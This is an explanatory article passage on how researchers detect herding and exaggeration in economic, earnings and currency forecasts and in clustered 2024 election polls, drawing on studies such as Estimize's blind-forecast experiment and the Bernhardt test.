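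Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found that reputation can distort forecasts even when there is nobody to copy. Suppose public information points to growth of 2.0%, and a forecaster's private analysis, which is equally reliable, points to 4.0%. Her honest forecast is the midpoint, 3.0%. If she reports it, clients who expect honesty will allow for the public information and work out that her analysis pointed to 4.0%. Once they know actual growth, they will judge her by how close that analysis came. She expects growth of 3.0%, so she would like them to think her analysis pointed to 3.0%. To give that impression, she has to report 2.5%, the midpoint between 2.0% and 3.0%.

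Leaning towards the public view only helps a forecaster whose clients don't expect it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once clients allow for it, forecasts stop leaning that way but become vaguer, because a forecaster can credibly tell clients whether her information points up or down, but not how strongly. Her wish to look like a good forecaster therefore makes her forecasts less informative.

### Standing out to win

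Newspapers often rank forecasters by accuracy. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, argue that the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of the public's attention, so coming first is worth far more than coming second. A forecaster whose number is near the consensus and proves right shares the credit with many others. If she chooses an unusual number, she is less likely to be right, but if she is, she gets almost all the credit.

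Ottaviani and Sørensen model this as a contest among a very large number of forecasters, in which those who are exactly right share the prize. Each forecaster weighs the chance of being right against the number of rivals who would be right too. When public and private information are equally reliable, forecasters in the model give private information a weight of 62% instead of the honest 50%, so the forecaster with the 4.0% analysis would report about 3.2%. Marinovic and colleagues combine the contest with the concern for reputation, and find that forecasts can be too cautious or too extreme, depending on which motive is stronger, and are honest only if the two balance.

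Analysts who are losing seem to act this way. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang studied competitions for "All-star" status and for advancement within firms, using data from 1991 to 2007. Analysts who were behind partway through were more likely than the leaders to make bolder forecasts from then on. The effect was stronger near the end and among inexperienced analysts. The result for inexperienced analysts does not necessarily conflict with the career findings, because an inexperienced analyst who is already losing has less to protect.

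Where forecasters work may also matter. In *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, Mitchell and Pearce found signs that independent forecasters on The Wall Street Journal's panel made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. An independent consultant probably gains more than a bank economist from a bold forecast that happens to be right.

Exaggeration makes the spread of forecasts harder to interpret. Forecasters who all believe the same story may publish very different numbers because each wants to be noticed, so a wide spread does not prove that they thought independently.

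### How far forecasters shade their reports

Economists often describe herding with a simple model in which a forecaster dislikes being wrong and also dislikes being far from the others. Let b be her honest belief, c the consensus, f the forecast she reports, and w the weight she puts on matching the others. She chooses f to minimize:

(1 − w)(f − b)² + w(f − c)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = (1 − w)b + wc, so she reports a weighted average of her belief and the consensus. If w = 0.4, her belief is 3.0 and the consensus is 2.0, she reports 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 2.6.

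Now suppose a whole panel does this. The panelists' beliefs average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1 point, and they all move their reports towards a published consensus of 2.0. The reports average 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The spread has shrunk by 40%, although none of the panelists has learned anything new.

The consensus also lags behind what the panelists think. If they shade their forecasts again next month, towards the new consensus of 2.6, their average rises to 2.84, and to 2.94 the month after. A single piece of news can therefore produce months of small revisions in the same direction. This might partly explain the climb in Bloomberg's recession odds during 2022.

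This kind of shading can't account for all the biases in forecasts. *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) compares analysts' forecasts of earnings and capital spending from 2007 to 2025. The same analysts, covering the same companies, revised their earnings forecasts too little and their capital spending forecasts too much. A wish to stay near the consensus explains why they revised too little, but not why they revised too much. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that analysts also like to believe their information is good, and can indulge this belief more freely when forecasting capital spending, because mistakes there take longer to discover and matter less to their careers.

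Forecasters often have to guess what the others will report. In the earlier example, the forecaster's public information points to 2.0 and her private analysis points to 4.0, so she thinks the true figure is about 3.0. She therefore expects the others' private information to point above 2.0. If everyone puts a weight of 0.4 on matching the others, she expects their average to be about 2.4 and reports 2.75.

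Some surveys ask forecasters to give probabilities for a range of outcomes. In *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, Jia, Keppo and Satopää (2022) extend the model to these surveys and find that herding forecasters shift the middle of their forecasts towards the others' and widen them. The forecaster in this version cares about how badly her forecast would score if the others were right, and a wide forecast scores less badly when it misses. If both kinds of information in the example are typically off by 1 point, her honest forecast is 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.71. With a weight of 0.4, she reports 2.75 with a standard deviation of 0.88. Herding therefore makes the panelists look more alike and less certain than they are.

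An older result is that better public information can make the typical forecast less accurate when forecasters report a single number and herd strongly, because they all rely too much on that information. Jia and colleagues find that this does not hold when forecasters report probabilities, because their forecasts are wider.

They applied the model to surveys by the European Central Bank and the Philadelphia Fed, and estimated that experts put a weight of about 19% on matching each other. With that weight, an expert who believed 3.0 and knew the consensus was 2.0 would report about 2.8. Estimated herding rose from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply in the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019.

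There is probably a lot of variation around the average. Jia and colleagues also compared how well the model and one with no herding predicted forecasts that they had left out. The herding model did better for 45% of the outcomes in the European survey and 57% in the Philadelphia one. Among the European outcomes with an estimated weight above 0.3, it did better for 79%.

Fear of embarrassment could lead to herding even in the Philadelphia Fed's survey, which is anonymous. Economists quoted by Ottaviani and Sørensen have argued that panelists may give the survey the same forecasts that they sell to clients, and those forecasts carry their names.

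### Hiding the crowd's forecasts

Models can show how herding might harm a consensus, but measuring the harm requires knowing what the same people would have forecast alone. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, came close to learning this using Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' earnings per share. About a third of the users they studied were financial professionals, and many of the rest were students or worked in other industries. Before forecasting, users could open a page showing the site's current consensus and everyone's individual forecasts.

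Da and Huang first used the site's records of who had opened the page to study 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015, each with at least ten forecasts. Forecasts by users who had looked at the page were about 0.7 cents more accurate. But for 59% of announcements, the average forecast of users who hadn't looked was closer to the actual earnings than the average of those who had. This comparison is limited because users chose whether to look, and those with little information of their own may have been the most likely to do so.

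Estimize therefore agreed to run an experiment in the second and third quarters of 2015. For randomly selected stocks, it showed randomly selected users a "blind" page that hid the site's consensus and other users' forecasts. Everyone could still see the Wall Street consensus, the average of professional analysts' forecasts. After a blind user made a forecast, the site restored the full page and let the user revise the forecast.

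Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the nearest forecast in time from a different user who could see the full page, if the two were at most 24 hours apart. They kept the 103 announcements that had at least 15 pairs. The two groups had similar experience and past accuracy, and 27% of each were professionals.

Forecasters who could see the others' forecasts were individually about 0.2 cents more accurate, and their forecasts were 11% less spread out. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of the 103 cases. Da and Huang put the chance of such a result at below 1 in 10,000 if the two averages were equally good. A coin-flip calculation gives about 1 in 40, which is still fairly good evidence.

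For the 13 stocks in the pilot round, they also compared the blind forecasts with the same users' revised ones. The blind average was closer for ten stocks, the revised average was closer for two, and the two averages tied on one. Most of the margins were tiny. The blind average was closer by a hundredth of a cent for Apple, while the revised average was closer by almost three cents for Gilead Sciences. The blind average's gains on the ten stocks and its losses on the two where it was further off both totaled about 3.2 cents. The larger randomized comparison is better evidence than the pilot.

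Convinced by the experiment, Estimize began in November 2015 to hide other users' forecasts from everyone until they had made their own. Its consensus had been more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment, when forecasts were visible, and was more accurate 64% of the time after the switch. Both figures cover the same 1,641 stocks and the same quarters of the year. This was a comparison of two periods, not a randomized test, so something else may have changed on the site or on Wall Street. The improvement was also smaller, and statistically weaker, for stocks with more than 30 forecasts.

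### Why individuals gained and the group lost

Da and Huang explain the result by splitting the consensus error into two parts:

squared error of the consensus = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and the consensus. If two people miss in opposite directions, their errors cancel in the average, and diversity measures how much they cancel.

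Suppose a company will earn $1.00 a share. Working alone, one forecaster predicts $0.90 and another predicts $1.08, so their average is $0.99, which is off by 1 cent. If the second forecaster sees the first forecast and moves halfway towards it, she reports $0.99. Her own error falls from 8 cents to 1 cent, but the average drops to $0.945 and its error rises from 1 cent to 5.5 cents, because her high forecast no longer offsets the low one.

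The same thing happens on average, even when every forecaster uses the available information perfectly. Suppose ten people each have one independent signal with an error variance of 1. In the blind version, they report their signals. In the open version, they forecast in turn, and each reports the average of their own signal and all the earlier ones, which they can work out from the earlier forecasts.

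| Expected value for ten forecasters | Blind | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the individuals | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Diversity | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Squared error of the consensus | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Individuals do much better in the open version, but the consensus does worse because it counts the early signals repeatedly. The first person's signal gets 29% of the weight in the final average, and the last person's gets 1%. In this idealized case, a reader could ignore the average and use the last forecast, which contains all ten signals. On a real website, nobody knows exactly what the earlier forecasters knew, so the information is harder to recover.

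Early errors did persist on Estimize. The more users had looked at the page before forecasting, the more likely the late forecasts were to be wrong in the same direction as the early ones. Da and Huang also measured users' influence, partly by how often people looked at one another's forecasts, and found that influential users were no more accurate than the rest. When influential users forecast above or below the current consensus, the final consensus still moved in the same direction.

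Overconfidence made Estimize users less likely to move towards one another. They gave their own information more weight than was statistically optimal, and the site's points system rewarded bold forecasts that came true. This kept more private information in the consensus, so overconfidence can make the consensus more accurate even though it makes individual forecasts worse.

The experiment also put the test for copying into practice. Forecasts spread apart when users couldn't see one another's, but only modestly. These users still saw the Wall Street consensus, read the same news and had presumably heard the same stories about the companies, so hiding the other forecasts removed only one source of their agreement.

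## Can copying be detected in the forecasts themselves?

Da and Huang could measure copying on Estimize because the site hid the crowd's forecasts from some users. But for most panels, researchers have only a record of who forecast what, when, and what happened. Economists have developed several tests for copying that need little more than this record, but they often give conflicting results, sometimes for the same forecasters.

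### Why closeness is not enough

The simplest approach is to measure how close the forecasts are to each other. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud (2004) examined analysts' forecasts of companies' earnings in the US, the EU, the UK and Japan from 1987 to 2004. They found that analysts agreed with each other five to ten times more than with the actual result, and attributed this to herding.

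Analysts who never see one another's work can produce the same pattern. Suppose ten analysts separately estimate a company's earnings, and their estimates fall within about 2 cents a share of each other. Six months later a fire closes the company's main factory and costs it 20 cents a share, so they all miss by about 20 cents. Forecasts made a year ahead leave out that year's surprises, so they can easily be much closer to each other than to the result.

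Tracking how analysts revise their recommendations doesn't solve the problem either. Ivo Welch reported in 2000 that analysts tend to revise their stock recommendations towards the consensus. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, quote his admission that he could not tell imitation from "a similar response by multiple analysts to the same underlying information". They make the same criticism of several other early studies, including Hong, Kubik and Solomon's finding that inexperienced analysts stay closer to the consensus.

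Researchers can't infer copying from similar forecasts unless they know how much honest forecasts should differ. Sampling theory provides an estimate of this for election polls, but nothing comparable exists for forecasts of earnings or growth.

### Which side of the forecast the outcome falls on

*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) needs no benchmark for the spread of forecasts because it looks instead at whether the outcome fell above or below each forecast.

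If an analyst honestly publishes the middle of the range she thinks possible, then as far as she can tell, actual earnings are as likely to come in above her forecast as below it. This must hold whatever she knew at the time, including the consensus. If she noticed that her forecasts were usually too high when they were above the consensus, she would start lowering them.

Copying upsets this balance. Suppose the consensus forecast for growth is 2.0%, but one forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve centred on 3.0%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If she reports 3.0%, growth has a 50% chance of falling below her forecast. If she moves towards the consensus and reports 2.6%, the chance drops to 34%. If she exaggerates her difference from the consensus and reports 3.4%, it rises to 66%.

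The test has three steps:

1. Take the forecasts that were above the consensus on publication (the "high" forecasts) and find the share for which the outcome fell below the forecast.
2. Take the forecasts that were below the consensus (the "low" forecasts) and find the share for which the outcome came in above the forecast.
3. Average the two shares.

An average below one half suggests herding, and one above it suggests anti-herding. Suppose a panel made 1,000 high forecasts, of which 580 were too high, and 1,000 low forecasts, of which 560 were too low. The shares, 58% and 56%, average 57%, so this panel seems to anti-herd.

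If an oil shock cuts every company's earnings, more of the same panel's forecasts turn out too high. The share of high forecasts that overshoot rises by 12 points to 70%, and the share of low forecasts that undershoot falls by 12 points to 44%, so the average is still 57%. The same thing happens if all the analysts are habitual optimists, or if they all trusted the same misleading report. Bernhardt and colleagues could therefore apply the test to analysts who share information without mistaking their shared errors for copying.

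Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, ran the test on 77,279 forecasts of German companies' annual earnings. They compared each forecast with the consensus of the day before, which they built from the other analysts' latest forecasts over the previous 90 days.

| Panel | High forecasts that were too high | Low forecasts that were too low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
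| Example, ordinary year | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| Example, bad year | 70% | 44% | 57% |
| German analysts, 1994–2005 | 61.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% |
| German analysts, 1998 | 86.0% | 18.5% | 52.3% |

The cancellation works less well when a shock is very large, because a share can't go below 0% or above 100%. If every forecast were too high, the shares would be 100% and 0%, and their average would be 50% however much the analysts exaggerated. A big shock can therefore hide herding or anti-herding, though it won't create either. In 1998, 83% of the German forecasts were too high, and the average was the lowest of any year. If errors are bell-shaped, removing the effect of the shock raises the 1998 average only to about 54%, so German analysts probably did exaggerate less that year.

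If all analysts exaggerated to the same degree, an average of 58.3% would correspond to moving each forecast away from the consensus by about a fifth of the analyst's own standard deviation, which is a fairly small distortion. It doesn't mean that analysts exaggerated 58.3% of their forecasts.

Naujoks and colleagues describe two ways the test can go wrong. Companies sometimes steer their reported earnings towards analysts' forecasts, so the outcome is no longer independent of the forecast. And some analysts may simply publish last year's earnings with a small adjustment. Such forecasts move too little, as a herding analyst's do, so the average falls below one half even if the analysts are lazy rather than herding. Naujoks and colleagues checked for such forecasts in the German sample as a whole and did not find them.

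### Do stock analysts herd or stand apart?

Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that US analysts don't herd but instead publish forecasts that overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. The German results agree, with the average above one half in every year from 1994 to 2005. It was higher for the most heavily covered companies (61.0%) than for the least covered (56.4%), as one would expect if analysts try harder to stand out when more of them cover a company.

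The economist Eric Zitzewitz had reached a similar conclusion in 2001, using US forecasts from 1993 to 1999. He estimated that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4, so an analyst who expected earnings to be 10 cents above the consensus would publish a forecast 24 cents above it. A reader could correct for this by dividing any analyst's distance from the consensus by 2.4.

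A factor of 2.4 is compatible with a shift of only a fifth of a standard deviation. If an analyst's honest forecast differs from the consensus by about 15% of her standard deviation, multiplying that difference by 2.4 moves her forecast by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Analysts who know little that the others don't can therefore greatly exaggerate their differences from the consensus without moving their forecasts very far.

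Jegadeesh and Kim found the opposite for stock recommendations. A "buy" rating can't later prove too high or too low, as an earnings forecast can, so they looked at share prices instead. If investors know that analysts dislike leaving the crowd, they will treat a rating that moves away from the consensus as a sign of strong information, and the price will react more. If analysts enjoy standing out, investors will read less into such a rating, and the price will react less. If analysts care only about being right, the distance from the consensus shouldn't affect the reaction.

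Their sample had 49,255 rating changes between November 1993 and December 2005, each of one step on a five-step scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". On average, each extra step between the new rating and the consensus added 0.75 percentage points to that day's price move. For example, an upgrade from "hold" to "buy" would raise the price by about 1.1 points more if the other analysts' average rating was "hold" than if it was halfway between "buy" and "strong buy". The difference in price was still there six months later, which suggests that investors weren't simply overreacting. It was larger for downgrades, for analysts at the largest brokerages, and for stocks on which analysts already agreed.

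The evidence is indirect, though, because an analyst may move towards the consensus just by being late. If she upgrades a stock in May on news that others acted on in March, the price already reflects the news and will hardly move, even if she has copied nobody. Jegadeesh and Kim got similar results when they kept only the changes that came at least five days after another analyst's, but this deals only with analysts who are a few days late, not those who are two months late.

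Analysts may really behave differently when they rate stocks, since cascades form more easily when people choose from a few options.

But researchers have also found herding in earnings forecasts. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* (2023) uses brokerage mergers as a natural experiment. When two brokerages that cover the same company merge, they often need only one analyst for it, so the company can lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to its prospects. The study relies on a result from game theory that when the group shrinks, forecasts should spread out if forecasters want to be close to one another and bunch together if they want to be far apart.

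Suppose forecasters dislike being far from the group's average, which includes their own forecast. If the others all agree, a forecaster who differs from them by 1 cent is half a cent from the average in a group of two and 0.95 cents from it in a group of 20, so dissent is more uncomfortable in the larger group. The study found strong evidence of herding, especially for companies that had few analysts to begin with.

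The evidence came from I/B/E/S, a database of analysts' forecasts. Naujoks and colleagues used the same database, but only its German forecasts. The merger result may reflect honest learning instead of a wish to conform. When a company loses an analyst, the others have one fewer forecast to learn from, so their forecasts would spread out somewhat even if they only wanted to be accurate.

Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Earnings Forecasts?*, tried to separate analysts' influence on each other from the effects of news that reaches them all. They estimate that when one analyst's new forecast is a cent above another's latest, the second analyst raises hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. They found no support for either herding or anti-herding driven by career concerns. Analysts seem to follow one another, but a sensible analyst might move a quarter or a third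 of the way towards a colleague's forecast simply because the colleague probably knows something.

### Opposite results for the same forecasters

The disagreements so far could come from differences between countries, periods or kinds of forecast. *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper by Allayioti and Garratt, gives a cleaner comparison because it applies several tests to the same currency forecasters. It uses forecasts for nine currencies against the US dollar, some going back to 1995 and all running to the end of 2024. Most came from investment banks, and a typical currency had 40 to 50 forecasters.

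One of their tests uses the way forecasters revise their forecasts. Suppose a bank repeatedly forecasts the euro's value at the end of the year. If it tends to lower its forecast after being above the consensus and raise it after being below, it seems to be moving towards the others. By this test, forecasters herded in nearly nine cases out of ten, where a case is one forecaster's record for one currency and one forecasting horizon. That result assumes they knew the current consensus when they made their forecasts. When Allayioti and Garratt assumed that forecasters knew only an older consensus, the proportion fell to a little under half.

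The Bernhardt test gave nearly the opposite answer. About 77% of forecasters had an average above one half, which points to anti-herding. A regression version of the test found neither herding nor anti-herding in about half the cases, and anti-herding in nearly all the rest. The two results conflict, since the same banks are unlikely to have been both moving towards the consensus and exaggerating their distance from it.

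Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, had already explained how such a contradiction could arise when forecasters ignore one another. Noise, by which he means any part of a forecast that doesn't make it more accurate, is enough to cause it. It can come from a misjudged piece of information, a fixed opinion about long-run growth, or a quirk of the forecaster's model.

Suppose the evidence supports a growth forecast of 2.0%, and each forecaster on a large panel reports that figure plus random noise. The consensus is 2.0%, but one forecaster says 2.5%. Because the noise is new in each survey and averages zero, her next forecast will on average be 2.0%. A researcher using the revision test will conclude that she moved to the consensus. Growth is as likely to be above 2.0% as below it, so it will probably be below 2.5%, and a researcher using the Bernhardt test will conclude that she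 exaggerated.

With bell-shaped errors and no private information, noise only about a quarter as large as the unforeseeable part of growth is enough to produce an average of 58% on the Bernhardt test, which is as far from one half as the German analysts were. Bernhardt and colleagues designed the test to be robust to errors that forecasters share, but noise consists of errors they don't share.

Slow updating also distorts the test results. If a forecaster revises her forecast only twice a year, the consensus moves with the news between her revisions. When she catches up with the news, she moves towards the consensus, whether or not she has looked at it. Something similar happens if each forecaster has only noisy information about the economy. The consensus averages out much of the noise, so each forecaster moves towards it as her own information improves. Clements shows that in this case,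 too, the revision test indicates herding and the Bernhardt type of test indicates anti-herding.

Researchers can also go wrong by assuming forecasters had information they didn't. Clements calculates that if the revision test assumes forecasters know the current consensus when they don't, a forecaster who is 1 point above it will seem to come down by the full point. Allayioti and Garratt's pooled estimates using the current consensus range from 0.75 to 0.97 points. If forecasters really conformed that strongly, their forecasts would soon become almost identical, but currency forecasts remain widely spread.

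Clements applied the tests to the Philadelphia Fed's survey for 1981 to 2013. About 60% of the inflation forecasters herded by the revision test, and about half exaggerated by a regression version of the Bernhardt test. A third test, adapted from work by Gallo, Granger and Jeon, isn't distorted by noise, and it pointed to copying or exaggeration for relatively few forecasters. Noise would produce this pattern of results, and Clements concluded that the evidence for either behavior was "far from compelling". He could not completely rule out copying. Blurred information distorts all three tests, and he left the problem of distinguishing it from herding to future research.

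His list of 20 earlier studies of economic and business forecasters also shows how much the findings depend on the method. Six of the seven studies published up to 2003 found herding. Of the 13 published from 2009 on, nine found anti-herding or deliberately extreme forecasts, and only one found herding alone. Forecasters may have changed, but the shift may also reflect the Bernhardt test, which appeared in 2006 and which several of the later studies used.

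Allayioti and Garratt accept that the signs of herding in their revision test are mostly an artifact. They have more confidence in the signs of anti-herding, partly because the Bernhardt test and its regression version agree. But noise biases both tests in the same direction, so their agreement adds little. Noise is also a very plausible explanation for currency forecasts. The one-month consensus forecasts had errors 30% to 53% larger than a forecast of no change in exchange rates. Forecasters who do worse than a no-change forecast probably differ mainly because of noise, and Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the differences to noise and differing views.

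Clements's argument is harder to apply to stock analysts, who talk to companies and study particular industries, and so are more likely than economists to have useful private information. Noise also can't easily explain Yin and Zhang's finding that analysts who are losing a contest become bolder as it nears its end. But noise could still explain the higher averages for heavily covered German companies. If those companies' earnings are easier to predict, the same amount of noise would have a larger effect on the test.

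### Estimating the amount of copying

Another option is to model how forecasters use information and estimate herding as part of that model. Keppo and Satopää (2024), in *Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data*, assume that forecasters receive partly overlapping streams of information and trade off being accurate against being close to the other forecasters. Keppo and Satopää estimate how much weight forecasters put on each goal from how their forecasts change over time.

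This partly answers Clements, because the model accounts for overlapping information. Forecasters who move together because they heard the same news don't automatically count as herding. In surveys of share price forecasts, Keppo and Satopää found that forecasters devoted 37% of their effort to making similar forecasts, roughly double the 19% that a similar model gave for professional economists in Europe and the US. In both groups, herding fell during the financial crisis and rose afterwards.

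Keppo's earlier talk on the same approach, *Shepherding the Herd*, conflicts more directly with Clements. Keppo reported substantial herding among inflation forecasters, which anonymous reporting can reduce.

The estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model gives each forecaster a weight of between 0 and 100% on matching the others, so it can't detect anti-herding, such as that of stock analysts who exaggerate by a factor of 2.4. If forecasters also use their information badly in a way the model leaves out, the estimate of herding may include part of that error. A weight of 37% is more informative than a verdict of "herding", but it is only as reliable as the model's description of how honest forecasters behave.

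### A story that everyone believes

Researchers use all of these methods to look for forecasters who report something other than what they believe or who change their forecasts because of one another, but forecasters who share a story may do neither.

Suppose 38 economists study the evidence carefully and all sincerely believe that fast disinflation always ends in a recession, so each lowers their growth forecast by 2 points. None of them adjusts a forecast to please clients or colleagues, and all give their private information its proper weight. The economy then grows faster than any of them predicted.

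The Bernhardt test would give them a perfect score. None of the high forecasts was too high and all of the low forecasts were too low, so the two shares are 0% and 100%. Their average is exactly 50%, as it should be for honest forecasters. The result is correct, since these forecasters were honest, but it does not show that a story had lowered every forecast by 2 points.

The cancellation that removed the effect of the oil shock also removes the effect of a shared story. In both cases all the forecasters miss in the same direction, so the test doesn't distinguish a shared false belief from shared bad luck. A test that responded to shared beliefs would also respond to oil shocks.

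The other methods also miss a shared story. Economists who believe the same story revise their forecasts together when news arrives, without any of them moving towards the rest. If one of them loses her job in a merger, the others still believe the story. Share prices won't reveal it if investors believe it too. In a model with overlapping information, like Keppo and Satopää's, a shared story would probably appear as more overlap.

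Naujoks and colleagues found that analysts covering the Neuer Markt, the German exchange for young growth companies, exaggerated their differences from the consensus during the technology boom, although many people blamed analysts for inflating the bubble by copying one another. The critics may still have been right that analysts were all carried away by the same idea about the internet, since forecasters who share a story can compete to stand out.

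Researchers can learn a little from the errors that the test cancels out. If a panel repeatedly errs in the same direction, its members may share a mistaken belief. Allayioti and Garratt found that a little over half of the consensus error in one month's currency forecasts typically carried over to the next month's. They list market narratives, slow updating and attention to other people's published views among the possible causes. But researchers can't tell from the errors alone which cause was at work. For growth forecasts, a story about disinflation might apply to only one or two episodes in a forecaster's career, which is too few to show a pattern.

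If forecasters believe a story to different degrees, the result of the Bernhardt test does change, but in a misleading direction. Suppose the evidence supports growth of 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Half the panel finds the disinflation story mildly convincing and forecasts 2.0%, while the other half finds it very convincing and forecasts 1.0%. The consensus is 1.5%. The high forecasts will be too high 31% of the time, and the low ones will be too low 93% of the time, for an average of 62%. A researcher would conclude that these forecasters were exaggerating to stand out, when they all believe the same story and differ only in how strongly they believe it.

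## Do election polls that agree too closely show copying?

Election polls have a benchmark for agreement that earnings and growth forecasts lack. Each poll questions a random sample of voters, so two pollsters working in the same week will get somewhat different results by chance. If their published results differ by less than chance would produce, something other than sampling is making them agree.

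### How far apart honest polls should be

In a tied race between a Democrat and a Republican, a poll's margin is the average of its responses when each Democratic supporter counts as +1 and each Republican supporter as −1. Each response then has a variance of 1, so with n respondents chosen at random, the margin has a variance of 1/n. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance miss, is 1/√n. For 1,000 respondents, that is 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

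Chance misses follow a bell curve. A margin of 2.5 points is 0.79 standard errors from a tie, and 57% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its center. In a tied race, about 57 in 100 honest polls should therefore show a margin of 2.5 points or less, and the other 43 should show a larger lead.

The election forecaster Nate Silver applied this reasoning to the 2024 presidential race between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, using October polls from the seven swing states. He calculated, in an article quoted by the blog Hot Air (2024), that a poll of 400 people has about a 40% chance of landing within 2.5 points of a tie. For the largest poll, with 5,686 people, the chance is almost 95%. He expected 55% of all the polls to land in that range, but almost 80% did. *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024) gives the count as 193 of 249. Silver put the chance of at least that many at 1 in 9.5 trillion.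 In Wisconsin, the share was 92%, with a chance of 1 in 2.8 million.

Josh Clinton and John Lapinski found much the same in 321 swing-state polls, in an NBC News analysis that NBC10 Boston republished as *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024). In a tied race, about 11% of polls should show an exact tie after rounding, but 21% did. They also expected about 32 polls to show margins above 5 points and found 9.

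Silver's odds depend on two assumptions. One is that the polls were independent, as he noted himself. The other is that each poll's chance error was as large as simple random sampling implies. Such long odds show that at least one of these was false, but they don't show which. (If the races were not quite tied, the clustering is even more surprising.)

### Weighting narrows the spread

Pollsters adjust their raw samples before publishing results. Some people answer surveys more readily than others, so pollsters give extra weight to underrepresented groups. Many also ask respondents how they voted in the last election and weight the sample so that those votes match the actual result. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted on party affiliation or past votes.

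*Herding, or judgment?* (Wang, 2024) responds to claims of herding by arguing that the routine step of weighting samples to a known partisan mix also shrinks the spread of poll results. In Wang's example, 45% of voters lean Democratic and back the Democrat with probability 0.9, 45% lean Republican and back the Democrat with probability 0.1, and the other 10% split evenly. He simulated 10,000 samples and weighted each to the 45/10/45 mix, and the results bunched together.

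A raw sample varies partly because of who happens to answer and partly because of how people within each group happen to vote. Weighting removes the first source of variation. Within the two partisan groups, the variance per respondent is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, and among independents it is still 1. The average is 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.424, compared with 1 before weighting, so the standard error falls by about 35%.

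| Respondents | Standard error, simple random sample | Polls within 2.5 points of a tie | Standard error, weighted as in Wang's example | Polls within 2.5 points of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.0 | 38% | 3.3 | 56% |
| 863 (the swing-state average) | 3.4 | 54% | 2.2 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 57% | 2.1 | 78% |
| 5,686 | 1.3 | 94% | 0.9 | over 99% |

A standard error of exactly 2 points would put 79% of polls in the range. If all of Silver's polls had used weights like Wang's, he should have expected about 75% of them to fall in the range instead of 55%. The chance of 193 or more of the 249 polls falling there would then be roughly one in five.

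Wang invented his proportions, though, and assumed a pollster who knows exactly how many voters lean each way. Real pollsters rely on people's memory of their last vote. They also use different methods, which should make their results differ more. Clinton and Lapinski point out that reasonable weighting decisions can move a result by up to 8 points, and they consider the spread from random sampling arguably the least one should expect. So the benchmark for polls is less exact than it first appears. Clinton and Lapinski still thought similar weighting was a more likely cause of the close agreement than copying.

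### Testing for copying

A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, examined the 2024 polls. In its report, *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues measured the spread of presidential polls within each swing state over the last two weeks of the campaign. The standard deviation averaged 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. The 2024 figure is close to the 2.2 points that Wang's example would give for a poll of average size.

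One study looked for copying by comparing each poll with the average of other firms' polls from the seven days before its release and from the seven days after. A firm that adjusts its numbers to match its competitors can only match polls that already exist, so its results should be closer to the earlier average. Overall, the polls were no closer to the earlier average than to the later one. Only one firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier average, which could easily be chance.

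This null result is weaker than it looks. In a heavily polled state where opinion barely moves, the polling averages before and after a release are almost the same, so a firm that shades its result towards one also shades it towards the other. Suppose each average covers ten polls, and a firm that interviews about 860 people moves every result 40% of the way to the earlier average. The spread of its results would fall from 3.4 points to about 2.1, enough to explain all the narrowing since 2020. But its polls would typically be 2.1 points from the earlier average and 2.2 from the later one, and that 0.1-point difference would be very hard to detect in one firm's polls.

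The task force also ran a reweighting experiment, which is better evidence. Pollsters had shared the individual answers behind 59 samples. Pasek and colleagues weighted the raw answers from every sample by the same method, matching them to common demographic targets and, for the 48 samples that recorded it, to the 2020 vote. The standard deviation of the errors was about 7.5 points in the raw samples, just under 5 with the firms' own weights, and about 4 with the common method. These figures are larger than 2.3 because the samples cover many kinds of contest. Nobody could have adjusted the reweighted results towards a polling average, yet they agreed about as closely as the published ones.

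The experiment shows that weighting was enough to produce the agreement, but it doesn't rule out copying. The firms also chose whether to share their data, and a firm that had been adjusting its results would have had good reason to refuse.

The subgroup results also don't show whether pollsters copied each other. Some polls had Harris winning Hispanic voters by 25 points and others had her behind, even though the pollsters largely agreed on the overall race. Weighting on past vote would produce this pattern because it pins down the total but lets the groups within it vary. Copying would probably produce the same pattern, since a pollster who copied would probably adjust only the headline number.

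### Polls that agreed and erred together

The 2024 polls mostly missed in the same direction. Pasek and colleagues found that 611 poll results from the final two weeks overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points on average, while the average error, regardless of direction, was 3.3 points.

| Year | Spread of swing-state presidential polls (points) | Average overstatement of Democrats, all offices (points) |
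|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 2020 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

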